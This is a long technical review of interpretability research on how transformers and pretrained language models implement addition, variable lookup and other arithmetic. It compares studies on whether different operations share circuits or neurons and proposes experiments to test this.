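The network adds modulo 59. A question might state c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, then ask for b + 19. There are twelve variable names, and each question sets its own values. Filler tokens at random places keep the network from relying on the position of an assignment. The plus sign comes first in the sum, as in "+ b 19 =", and the network gives its answer at the "=".

The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP layer of 512 units. Exoo and colleagues left out the MLP that would normally follow the first attention layer because the task didn't need it. The table shows what each layer adds at each token, leaving out anything that doesn't affect the answer.

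| | b | 17 | + | b | 19 | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 1 | | label for b | | | | labels for b and 19 |
| Attention layer 2 | | | | | | values 17 and 19 |
| MLP | | | | | | answer 36 |

In the first attention layer, each assigned number attends to the token just before it, so the 17 picks up a label for b. The "=" attends to the two operands and picks up a label for each. In the second layer, tokens attend to other tokens that carry the same label, so the "=" attends to the 17. It also attends to the 19, which needs no lookup. The "=" now holds both values, and the MLP adds them.

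This lookup is a variant of the induction head, a common circuit in transformers. If X was followed by Y earlier in the text, an induction head predicts Y when X appears again. Here the head retrieves the number that followed b, but passes it to the MLP instead of giving it as the answer.

The MLP receives a blend of the two values that doesn't preserve their order. Order doesn't matter for addition, but a network with this layout would need some extra signal to subtract.

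### Evidence for a single adder

The network has only one MLP, so sums with numbers and sums with variables both have to pass through it. Its 512 units could still form two adders, one for each kind of question, if their input differed between the two kinds. Exoo and colleagues therefore compared the vectors that enter the MLP. "3 + 4" and "b + 4" with b = 3 produced nearly the same vector, while questions with different numbers did not. The input therefore contained little information that two separate adders could have used to distinguish the two kinds of question.

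The vector was also almost exactly the sum of the two numbers after each was converted with the second layer's weights, with no other information from the question. Exoo and colleagues fed these calculated vectors straight into the MLP, bypassing attention. This is in effect a retention test, since none of the lookup remains. The isolated adder got 99.94 per cent of all pairs right, failing on two of 3,481.

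Exoo and colleagues also trained linear probes, which can use only weighted sums, to read the network's answer. The probes failed before the MLP and succeeded after it. The failure shows that attention had not already done the addition. The success was expected, because the network's own last step is a weighted sum. Inside the MLP, the inputs to the units rise and fall in waves, as in the periodic algorithm for modular addition. The one unit they show in detail follows frequency 11.

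The evidence does not include an intervention on the MLP while the whole network runs. One could patch the activity of the MLP units on 17 + 20 into the question b + 19. If the network uses a single adder, the answer should change from 36 to 37. Removing all the units that follow one frequency should also harm sums with variables as much as sums with numbers.

### Pairs and positions it had not seen

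Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30 per cent of the number pairs from training. If they withheld 1 and 3, the network was not trained on 1 + 3, or on c + 3 with c = 1. It still got 99.4 per cent of such questions right. They also kept certain variables on one side of the plus sign during training. After training on questions like 14 + b, the network answered questions like b + 14 correctly 99.6 per cent of the time.

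Both results required enough training data. In separate runs of 30,000 steps, the network generalised to unseen number pairs only if it had trained on at least about a quarter of all pairs. To handle sums of two variables, it needed roughly one training question of that kind for every five with numbers alone.

These scores show that both the adder and the lookup follow general rules, but they don't show that there is only one adder. A second adder, used only for variables, could have learned to handle unseen pairs too. A better test would withhold the pair 1 and 3 only from questions with variables. If the network has one adder, it will have learned 1 + 3 from the questions with numbers and should get c + 3 right at once. If it has two, its accuracy might be lower on the withheld pairs than on pairs it had also seen with variables.

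### The adder comes first

The order of learning is further evidence of a shared adder. In the first 5,000 steps, the network learned to add numbers but not to look up variables reliably. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, its accuracy on questions with variables rose sharply, as the "=" began to attend to both operands and to match their labels. The network had taken thousands of steps to learn to add, so it is unlikely to have built a second adder in those 100 steps.

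One group of questions lagged far behind. Until about step 14,500, the network failed completely on sums of two variables with b on the right. In the first layer, the "=" attended to b less than to other variables, so the second layer didn't fetch its value. The adder had worked for thousands of steps by then, and only the lookup had to improve. (Exoo and colleagues are inconsistent about b: their description of the data bars it from the left of the plus sign, while their analysis of these errors says the right.)

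The detailed analysis comes from this one training run. A second run showed the same two jumps in accuracy at different times, but k, the variable on the left, was the one that lagged. Exoo and colleagues say that the attention patterns were the same in every run, but they report tests of the adder only for the run analyzed in detail.

They explain why the lookup follows the adder with a simplified mathematical model, in which the adder already works. Take b + 19 with b = 17. If the "=" gives a share r of its attention to the 19 and a share s to the 17, the adder produces these scores:

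score for 19 + 19 = 38: r²

score for 17 + 17 = 34: s²

score for 17 + 19 = 36: 2rs

At first the "=" attends mostly to the 19, because it is a number in an operand's position, so 38 has the highest score. More attention to the 17 raises the score of the right answer, so training strengthens whatever makes the "=" attend to the 17. The right number and its position change from question to question, but the right number always shares a label with the "=", and the network therefore learns to match labels.

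The formulas may also explain why accuracy jumps. If r and s add up to 1, the right answer scores highest once s exceeds one third, so a gradual shift of attention can produce a sudden rise in accuracy.

Exoo and colleagues prove that a single training step can create this matching if the question is much longer than the number of variables. Their experiment uses 16-token questions and 12 variables. The proof's error terms are then of the order of 12 × (1/59 + 1/16), or about 0.95, which is nearly as large as the matching itself (size 1), so the proof is more an illustration of the idea than a description of this network.

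Other arithmetic networks learn their skills in a less intuitive order. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, although carries pass from the units digit upward. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit with a random one, the networks failed to learn the lower digits even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Learning one skill can also interfere with another. In a network that compared two numbers, learning when to answer "equal" temporarily made it worse at comparing thousands digits.

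Zhao and colleagues propose that a network first learns the easiest relations in the data, and that these make others learnable. The order of learning in *Assign and Add* is consistent with this. The network can learn addition from sums with numbers without looking up any variables, but looking up a variable's value improves its answers only once it has an adder that can use the value.

### Why there was no second adder

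In this transformer, a 17 that stands for b and a 17 written in the sum are the same token, and the second attention layer converts both with the same weights. Attention therefore brings both kinds of operand to the same place in the same format, so one adder can handle both, and a second would bring no benefit in training. In the double-addition experiment, by contrast, the two pairs of numbers reached the hidden layers in different formats.

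In 2020, Csordás and colleagues doubted that attention would solve the reuse problem in general. But they thought it might help if all the operations in a block had the same inputs and outputs and the block carried out only one operation at a time. The network in *Assign and Add* meets both conditions.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two experiments differ in other ways that could matter. The transformer gives every answer on the same outputs, has only one small MLP, and already had a working adder when it began to learn lookups. Each of these makes sharing more likely, so reuse is less surprising here than it would have been in 2020.

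An experiment could change only the format. Every sum would have either two numbers or two variables, and the assignments would use a second set of symbols, such as Roman numerals, with one token for each value. The network would have to compute 17 + 19 in some questions and b + c, with b = XVII and c = XIX, in others. The experimenter would then remove the MLP units that matter most for sums with numbers. If reuse depends on a common format, this should reduce accuracy on sums with variables less than it would in a network that uses ordinary numerals throughout. If accuracy falls just as much, either the network has learned to translate XVII into the format of 17, or reuse has some other cause. Comparing the vectors that enter the MLP would distinguish these explanations. Repeating the experiment with a network that has already learned to add numbers would test the effect of learning order.

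Experiments outside arithmetic suggest that networks often fail to develop a common format on their own. *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) reports that transformers often fail to bring information to the right operation at the right time. Adding gates and a modified form of attention let the network apply longer chains of functions than those it was trained on.

The same researchers set a harder test in *CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022). They split the functions into two groups, trained networks on chains from one group at a time, and tested them on chains that alternated between the groups. Accuracy exceeded 95 per cent in only 32 per cent of the new network's runs and 20 per cent of runs of a transformer that applied the same layer repeatedly. In a failed run, the two groups of functions used different vectors for the same symbol, so one group could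 not use the other's results. Successful runs had one vector per symbol. Reusing a layer's weights therefore did not guarantee a common format.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) came closer to testing position and format separately, though with facts instead of sums. Its transformer had to combine pairs of facts, for example to work out when someone's wife was born. The training data included 95 per cent of the facts both alone and in combinations, and the other 5 per cent only alone. After ordinary training, the transformer could not combine facts from the 5 per cent.

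Venuto and Venuto then presented facts again, with a filler token that moved each one to the position of the second fact in a combined question. The network learned to combine the 5 per cent as well when they did this for all the facts, but not when they did it only for the 5 per cent. The two groups of facts therefore had to appear in the same format, as well as in the right position. This supports the hypothesis, although looking up a stored fact may work differently from adding.

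### When one lookup is not enough

Each question in *Assign and Add* contains a single addition. If a question defined c as b + 4 and then asked for c + 19, the network might still need a second adder in a later layer, even with routing that lets one adder serve both numbers and variables. Similarly, a × b × c would need two multipliers. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) makes a similar argument for looking up one fact after another.

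Giving different layers the same weights can help a network generalise. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a network generalised well on combinations of facts when its lower four layers had the same weights as its upper four.

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, applied this principle to arithmetic modulo 23. Their questions define variables in terms of other variables, and the network passes the whole question through the same block of layers repeatedly. In each pass, the first layer fetches the names of the variables in a formula and the second fetches their values. They found a modular addition algorithm in the feedforward part of the block. After training on questions with at most 32 variables, the network perfectly solved questions several times larger.

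This is a second case of one adder computing many sums, but here the network's design largely ensures reuse. The network uses the same weights on every pass. Altabaa and colleagues also trained it on the intermediate results and made it express them in a fixed set of discrete states, so a value has the same format after every pass.

A lookup also works only when there is a number to find. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave small transformers up to 200 solved examples of operations such as addition modulo 3 to 10. The symbols in these examples changed meaning with every sequence and never stood for stated numbers. The networks learned to solve new examples without the periodic adder. They copied answers from matching examples, recognised the symbol that acts like zero, and used the examples to rule out answers.

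A single attention head copied the answer both when the same example had appeared earlier and when it had appeared with its operands swapped. Patching in that head's activity raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average for exact repeats and by 0.48 for swapped ones.

### Working out a new rule from examples

A transformer can also combine arithmetic skills to solve tasks it was not trained on. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on rules of the form ax + by modulo 29. The network is given up to 32 examples of x, y and the result, but not a and b, and has to answer new questions that follow the same rule. After training on 256 or more of the 841 possible rules, a six-layer network could handle rules it had not seen.

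He and colleagues identify two methods. Suppose the hidden rule is 2x + 5y modulo 29, and one example gives 19 for x = 2, y = 3. For x = 4, y = 6, the network can double the example's result to get 38, which is 9 modulo 29. This method, which they call ratio matching, works only if the new x and y are a multiple of those in some example. The other method, modular regression, combines examples. If a second example gives 2 for x = 1, y = 0, then x = 5, y = 6 is twice the first example plus the second, so the result is 2 × 19 + 2 = 40, which is 11 modulo 29.

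Ratio matching requires the network to encode numbers suitably and to multiply them. Modular regression also requires addition, but in principle it can answer every question from two examples with different ratios. Ratio matching can answer only about a third of all questions, even with ten different ratios. A two-layer network used ratio matching no matter how many examples it received. A four-layer network switched to modular regression when it had enough examples, and was then almost perfectly accurate on unseen rules.

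The two-layer network had therefore learned to multiply but could hardly add results together, so it is plausible that the two skills have separate mechanisms. He and colleagues found attention heads that arrange numbers in circles according to their discrete logarithms, which suits multiplication. Activity later in the network was similar for pairs with the same ratio of y to x, which suggests that an MLP layer had divided y by x. But they found no clear sign of addition in the MLP layers, and they did not remove any part of the network to see which method failed.

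The combination of skills was also fragile. Training failed unless every batch gave each rule the same number of sequences and used the same x and y for all the rules. In a six-layer network trained on 256 rules, the ability to solve unseen rules appeared and then faded with further training, probably because the network came to rely on memorised rules instead.

The four-layer network would be a good place to look for separate parts for addition and multiplication. Removing whatever multiplies should disable both modular regression and ratio matching, while removing whatever adds should disable only modular regression.

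## Addition, subtraction and multiplication inside pretrained language models

A pretrained language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, some of which contains sums. It has no separate outputs for each operation. If addition and multiplication use different parts of the model, the reason must be something other than separate outputs, which were part of the reason in Shi and colleagues' network.

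Those parts are harder to find in a pretrained language model than in a small network. Meta's Llama 3 8B has eight billion weights and 32 layers, each with about 14,000 MLP neurons. Nobody can test it on every question it might receive, and it makes mistakes.

A pretrained language model may not have one exact method for arithmetic. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues proposed that language models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer between 200 and 290, or an answer that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Each neuron raises the scores of all the numbers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the highest score because it fits the most patterns. The frequencies in a small modular adder combine in a similar way, since each one also favours several wrong answers.

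### A group of neurons for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that handle a single column of a sum. ("Modular" here refers to separate modules for the digits, not to remainders.) Llama 3 reads and writes every number up to 999 as one token, so its input and output don't force it to work digit by digit. Their test questions were 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, all without carries.

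For each neuron and each column, they calculated a Fisher score:

F = variation in activity between digit pairs / variation in activity within digit pairs

In the units column, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 have the same digit pair, 7 and 1. A neuron gets a high score for the units if its activity is similar on all questions with this pair and different on questions with a different pair, such as 4 and 2. A neuron whose activity depends on the hundreds digits gets a low score for the units, because the hundreds digits vary freely among questions with the same units digits.

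They then patched each group of high-scoring neurons. For example, the model normally answers 578 to 347 + 231. They replaced the values of its units-digit neurons in layers 15 to 24 with their values on 261 + 512, which is 773. If the group controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the answer changed to exactly the predicted number.

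| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| OLMo 2 7B | addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

Baeumel and colleagues tried seven cut-offs for the Fisher score and report the most effective one for each group, so these results are best cases. Still, the effects were specific to the digit. When they patched the hundreds group during addition in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the predicted answer rose by 46 percentage points, and that of any other mixture of the two answers' digits rose by no more than about 5.

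The patches also did some general damage. Patching the units group took 79 points from the original answer, but numbers that mixed digits from the two answers gained only 49 points in total. The other 30 points went to numbers that were not such mixtures.

Baeumel and colleagues also tested how the units group affects carries. In 347 + 415 = 762, the units digits produce a carry. When the units group from sums like this was patched into sums like 347 + 231 = 578, answers like 572 gained much more probability than answers like 582, which include the carry. The units group therefore seems to supply a digit without its carry. Quirke and colleagues' small transformers similarly have separate nodes for base sums and carries.

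### How many neurons addition and subtraction share

Baeumel and colleagues identified the digit groups separately for each operation, and they call the circuits for addition and subtraction largely distinct. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B, the two operations shared on average 19 per cent for the units digit, 9.2 per cent for the tens and 19.8 per cent for the hundreds.

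Two random lists of 100 neurons from 14,000 would share only 0.7 per cent of their neurons, by the formula for chance overlap given earlier. The units lists share about 27 times as many as that, and the tens lists about 13 times as many. Addition and subtraction are therefore far from independent in this model, even though most of the neurons in their lists differ.

The percentages usually fall as the lists get longer, but converting them into numbers of neurons suggests that this fall is not further evidence of separation. The table gives three examples, with the chance level for comparison.

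| Neurons shared | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 250 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens, layer 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Units, layer 20 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hundreds, layer 19 | 24 | 44 | 110 | 214 | 448 |
| Two random lists | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 18 | 71 |

In layer 16, the two operations' lists for the tens supposedly gain no shared neurons as they grow from 50 neurons to 1,000, although unrelated lists of 1,000 would share about 71. The same thing happens for the tens in six of the ten layers. Most likely, at least one of the lists contained fewer than 1,000 neurons, perhaps because it included only those above some minimum score, but the calculation still divided by 1,000. If so, the low percentages for long lists are an artefact, and some of the figures for the top 100 may also be too low. In layer 19, where the lists for the hundreds apparently did contain 1,000 neurons,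 the two operations share almost half of them.

Other features of the comparison could make the operations look more different than they are. Without carries, the two digits in each column of an addition sum to at most 9. If the subtractions involved no borrowing, the first digit in each column was at least as large as the second. In that case, only 30 of the 55 digit pairs that can occur in the units column of an addition can also occur in a subtraction (2 + 7 is allowed, but 2 − 7 is not). Some neurons may therefore rank higher for one operation because of the digits it involved. Restricting both operations to the same 30 pairs would help, as would measuring how closely two lists of neurons for addition agree when they come from different halves of the questions.

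The top 100 neurons are also a small part of the groups that Baeumel and colleagues patched. The three addition groups, one for each digit, together included about 60 per cent of the neurons in each layer. If the subtraction groups were equally large, at least a fifth of the neurons in each layer would have to be in groups for both operations.

A high Fisher score doesn't show that a neuron adds or subtracts. One neuron in layer 15 responds when the second number ends in 2, and one in layer 21 responds when the answer ends in 6. Either could be useful for any operation, so neurons like these should appear on both lists. Some of the remaining neurons might calculate a sum or a difference, but Baeumel and colleagues' experiments don't establish this, because they only patched additions into additions and subtractions into subtractions.

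Patching activity from one operation into another would be more informative. An experimenter could record the activity of addition's units group on a sum that ends in 3 and put it into a subtraction. If the model's answer to the subtraction then ended in 3, the two operations would be using the same neurons in the same way to represent the answer's last digit.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

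In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The calculations covered all four basic operations.

For each operation and format, they ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards by how much each one affected the answer. They used a fast estimate to pick 2,000 candidates in each layer, then patched these one at a time to get the final order. They kept the neurons that ranked near the top in all three formats. The rankings agreed most across formats for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less for longer lists, so the most important neurons are the least tied to a format.

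They tested these shared neurons in two ways. In the keep-only test, they fixed every other MLP neuron from layer 16 onwards at its average value. In the knockout test, they fixed only the shared neurons this way. Both tests left attention and the first 16 layers intact, so the model could still process the question and move the numbers to where they were used.

For addition and subtraction, keeping only roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer gave a score close to the full model's. For multiplication and division, the score rose more gradually as more neurons were kept. Removing the shared neurons quickly lowered the score for every operation, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

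The score is not accuracy. Naganna and colleagues divide the right answer's score by the highest score that any answer receives, and then measure

faithfulness = (ratio with the circuit − ratio with everything ablated) / (ratio in the full model − ratio with everything ablated)

Suppose a circuit scores the right answer 19 and a wrong one 20, a ratio of 0.95. If the ratio is 1 in the full model and 0.45 with everything ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is about 0.91, even though its answer is wrong. A circuit with high faithfulness may therefore get many fewer answers right than the full model.

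The slower recovery of multiplication could mean that products need more neurons than sums, as they needed more weights in Csordás and colleagues' networks. But the test included only neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. If the important neurons for products overlap less across formats, the shared set will omit more of what multiplication needs, regardless of the full circuit's size. Keeping the top neurons for a single format would help distinguish these explanations. Division is even harder to interpret because its whole-number answers vary much less.

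Naganna and colleagues found the neurons for all four operations, but they compared formats within each operation, not the operations with one another. The natural next step would be to knock out the addition neurons and test the model on multiplication. Until someone does this, the neurons necessary for addition could equally well be ones the model needs for any numerical answer.

Naganna and colleagues trained a single linear probe on all four arithmetic operations, and from layer 19 of Llama 3 8B onwards it could read the answer in more than half of cases. By that stage the model seems to represent the answers to all four operations in much the same form, so any neuron that helps to store or output the answer could matter to all of them.

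The same point affects their most striking result. They took questions that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures mostly come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

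But the copied neurons ran from layer 16 to the end of the model, including layers where the answer is already readable, so the copy may have delivered a finished answer. This would still show that the answer has a compatible form in symbols, words and code, but not that the same neurons calculate it. Copying only the neurons in layers 16 to 18 would be a better test.

Naganna and colleagues also labelled each shared neuron with the kinds of pattern it responds to, such as a range of answers or a particular remainder. The labels matched exactly across all three formats for 54 per cent of addition neurons, but for only 20 to 25 per cent of those for each of the other operations. The average overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most shared neurons therefore have similar but not identical roles across formats.

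### One adder for numbers, months and hours

The calculation itself is easier to locate in questions like "what month is six months after August?" Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though language models store the months in a circle, which they could use to add directly. A small transformer trained only on such questions might add on a circle with twelve positions, like the networks that add modulo a prime.

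One study first looked for small sets of directions in the model's activity that represent the month, the number of months to add, or the answer. A training procedure chose directions so that swapping the activity along them between questions gave the predicted result. For example, putting the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. The study did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums of numbers up to 100.

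In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, such swaps succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, swapping the month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, and the answer had begun to appear. This suggests the layer combines the two inputs. Ordinary addition showed the same pattern.

The strongest evidence comes from patching between kinds of question, which the training procedure did not cover. Putting the answer directions from 6 + 8 into a question about months should give February, and such patches succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time for each of months, weekdays and hours. Patching in the reverse direction, from six months after August into an ordinary sum, should give 14. These reverse patches produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never produced a month. The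 model also distinguished 3 from 15 at this stage, although both correspond to March.

Llama often fails on questions like "twenty months after October", sometimes because it adds correctly but then fails to convert the total to a month. When Feucht and colleagues patched questions it had got wrong into ordinary sums, the model gave the right total (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of interventions.

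They traced much of this addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. They chose neurons whose output weights pointed strongly along the answer directions for ordinary addition. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The second test kept the rest of the model intact, so it shows only how well the model adds when layer 18 is reduced to these 28 neurons.

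When they applied the same selection to the other questions, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 except one neuron for hours. Randomly chosen sets of 16 and 28 neurons would almost never share even one.

Months and weekdays may need fewer neurons because their totals are smaller. The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps as the total increases. For a total of 22, the period-10 group indicates a final digit of 2, and the period-2 group indicates an even number. The longer periods distinguish 22 from 12 and 72. In Feucht and colleagues' questions, weekday totals never exceed 21, so the longest periods add little information.

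All six periods divide 100, so each group has the same activity for 14 as for 114. This would explain why some patches gave answers 100 too high.

This is a decimal version of the clock scheme. A neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums, applies a smooth version of ReLU to the first, and multiplies the result by the second. It can therefore compute the products in the clock identities more directly than a neuron with only one sum. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number with the first sum and the other number with the second.

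Feucht and colleagues also pushed the model towards a chosen total by changing its activity along the periodic directions. They learned these directions only from ordinary sums, but the directions also worked for months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, so these directions probably don't carry everything that later layers use.

The periodic groups may partly be the digit groups of Baeumel and colleagues, described differently. A neuron with period 10 depends only on the units digit of the total, so it should get a high Fisher score for that digit. Both studies also found neurons that distinguish even totals from odd ones.

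The two descriptions predict different results for carries, though. Suppose an experimenter patches the units digit of 578 to 2. If the remaining neurons encode only that the last two digits are near 78, the model should give 582 a higher probability than 572, because 82 is closer to 78 than 72 is. If they encode a tens digit of 7, 572 should be more probable. Baeumel and colleagues found that answers without the carry gained more probability on average, which favours a separate tens digit. But for some pairs of digits both descriptions predict the answer without the carry, so one would need to look at individual pairs to distinguish them.

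Llama's adder is a much larger example of the reuse that Exoo and colleagues found for numbers and variables. It also fits the hypothesis that reuse depends on a common format, since the model turns "August" and "six" into numerical form before layer 18. But Feucht and colleagues tested only addition, leaving out questions like "what month is four months before July?", so it is unknown whether subtraction uses the same 28 neurons. If the model subtracts by reversing the sign of the second number, as a modular adder could, removing those neurons should ruin subtraction too.

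### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

A sub-circuit for addition should recur across different sums and matter more to addition than to other tasks. Li and Subramani measured both properties in five language models with two to four billion weights. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions, two tasks that require finding information in the prompt, and two sets of science questions.

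For each of 1,000 questions per task, they scored every part of the model and took the top 10 per cent as that question's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the question circuits. They measured consistency as the share of a question's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by comparing the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

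They did this for large parts (attention heads and whole MLP layers) and for individual MLP neurons, using two scoring methods. EAP-IG uses slopes measured at several points between the original question and an altered one to estimate the effect of patching a part. RelP uses a similar calculation but replaces the slope with a signal designed to preserve total importance from layer to layer.

| Parts | Scoring method | Consistency, median | Extra damage to own task, percentage points |
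|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of large parts are therefore consistent but barely specific, and circuits made of neurons are the reverse. Replacing the removed parts' activity with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

Whole MLP layers may be too large a unit to show whether arithmetic operations use separate circuits. Google's Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP layers, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 of them. The circuits for the other tasks have 23 parts on average, nearly all of them MLP layers. If the MLP layers in each circuit were chosen at random, addition would share about 20 with another task, which is the number it does share. Removing 24 of 26 MLP layers would damage almost any ability, and only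 two layers remain outside the circuit for a random comparison. A test on whole layers also could not detect separate adders and multipliers inside the same MLP layer.

Low consistency among neurons is also weaker evidence than it looks. An adder could have ten neurons, one for each possible last digit, each active only when the answer ends in its digit. It would use the same ten neurons throughout, but each would appear in the circuits for only about a tenth of the questions. None would reach the required half, so the adder would have a consistency of zero. If language models rely on neurons that respond to particular digits or ranges, a consistency of about 4 per cent is unsurprising.

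Directions in the activity seem to describe addition more consistently than neurons do. For Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the model's activity as a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. The consistency of addition rose from 4 per cent to 41 per cent, by far the largest change for any task. Removing addition's circuit of directions eliminated the model's accuracy on addition, while removing another task's circuit reduced it much less. Addition in this model may therefore resemble the hand-built network C, where each operation has its own direction but no units of its own.

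Addition was also the exception when Li and Subramani separated the components two tasks share from those specific to one task. The test covered only large components that appeared in the circuit of every question. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. For the other five tasks, removing the task-specific components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Removing the addition-specific components cut accuracy on addition by 95 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks.

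This is good evidence that these models have parts for addition that they don't need for science questions or for finding a name in a sentence. But addition was the only arithmetic task, so this is no evidence that addition and subtraction use separate parts. The same parts might handle every question that contains numbers. Including subtraction and multiplication tasks would directly test whether different operations have separate sub-circuits, which is the question studied in the small-network experiments.

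Some of these results depend more than others on the scoring method. The two methods choose different large parts for the same task, and they also give different results for how much those parts matter. Removing the EAP-IG circuits reduced accuracy more than removing random parts did, by an average of 56 per cent of the original accuracy. For the RelP circuits, the difference was only 11 per cent. The apparent specificity of the RelP circuits came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the extra loss of accuracy was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was close to zero.

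The methods gave nearly the same average necessity for neurons, 49 and 50 per cent. Addition was also the only task where they found reasonably similar sets of neurons, with an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.32 to 0.43. Claims about the neurons for addition therefore depend less on the search method than claims about its heads and MLP layers.

### What changes with scale and with text

The small networks either learned an operation almost perfectly or, in cases such as x³ + xy² + y, failed to generalise, but language models are more uneven. Naganna and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B got 75 per cent of products right when they were written in symbols, 97 per cent in code and 65 per cent in word problems. For the smallest Llama model, the figures were 21, 73 and 48 per cent. The products are the same in all three formats, so a model may have a working mechanism for multiplication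 and still fail to use it. Most experiments on language models use only questions that the model answers correctly, so their results may not describe what happens when it gets a question wrong.

The mixture of training data also matters. Li and Subramani compared released versions of OLMo 2 1B from different stages of training and found that accuracy on addition rose from 2 to 37 per cent during a short final stage with specially selected data. Text also contains many situations that call for the same sum, such as dates, times and prices. A general adder is useful in all of them, whereas Csordás and colleagues' network could do its whole task with two adders that each handled different questions.

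Negative results are less certain in larger models. Baeumel and colleagues' patches changed far fewer answers in Llama 3 70B than in the model with eight billion weights. The larger model may have more copies of each mechanism, or the search may have found a smaller part of it. The claim that 28 neurons do most of the adding in layer 18 also doesn't establish what the other layers contribute. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods even in that layer, because keeping only the 28 reduced accuracy mostly on sums of two large numbers.

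Separation between operations could also look different in a model that uses approximate rules. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies that their modular addition model used, its accuracy fell to chance. When Feucht and colleagues removed two neurons that distinguish odd from even, Llama shifted some of its probability to neighbouring answers, so 13 and 15 became more likely when the correct answer was 14.

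A neuron that makes even answers more likely can serve both addition and multiplication if another component determines whether the answer is even. A neuron that detects when both numbers are odd is also useful for both operations, but it must make even answers more likely for addition and odd answers more likely for multiplication. A single layer could therefore use some rules for both operations and others for only one. One could test this by removing the neurons for one rule at a time, such as the two that handle odd and even, and checking whether the model loses the same information about the answer in addition, subtraction and multiplication.
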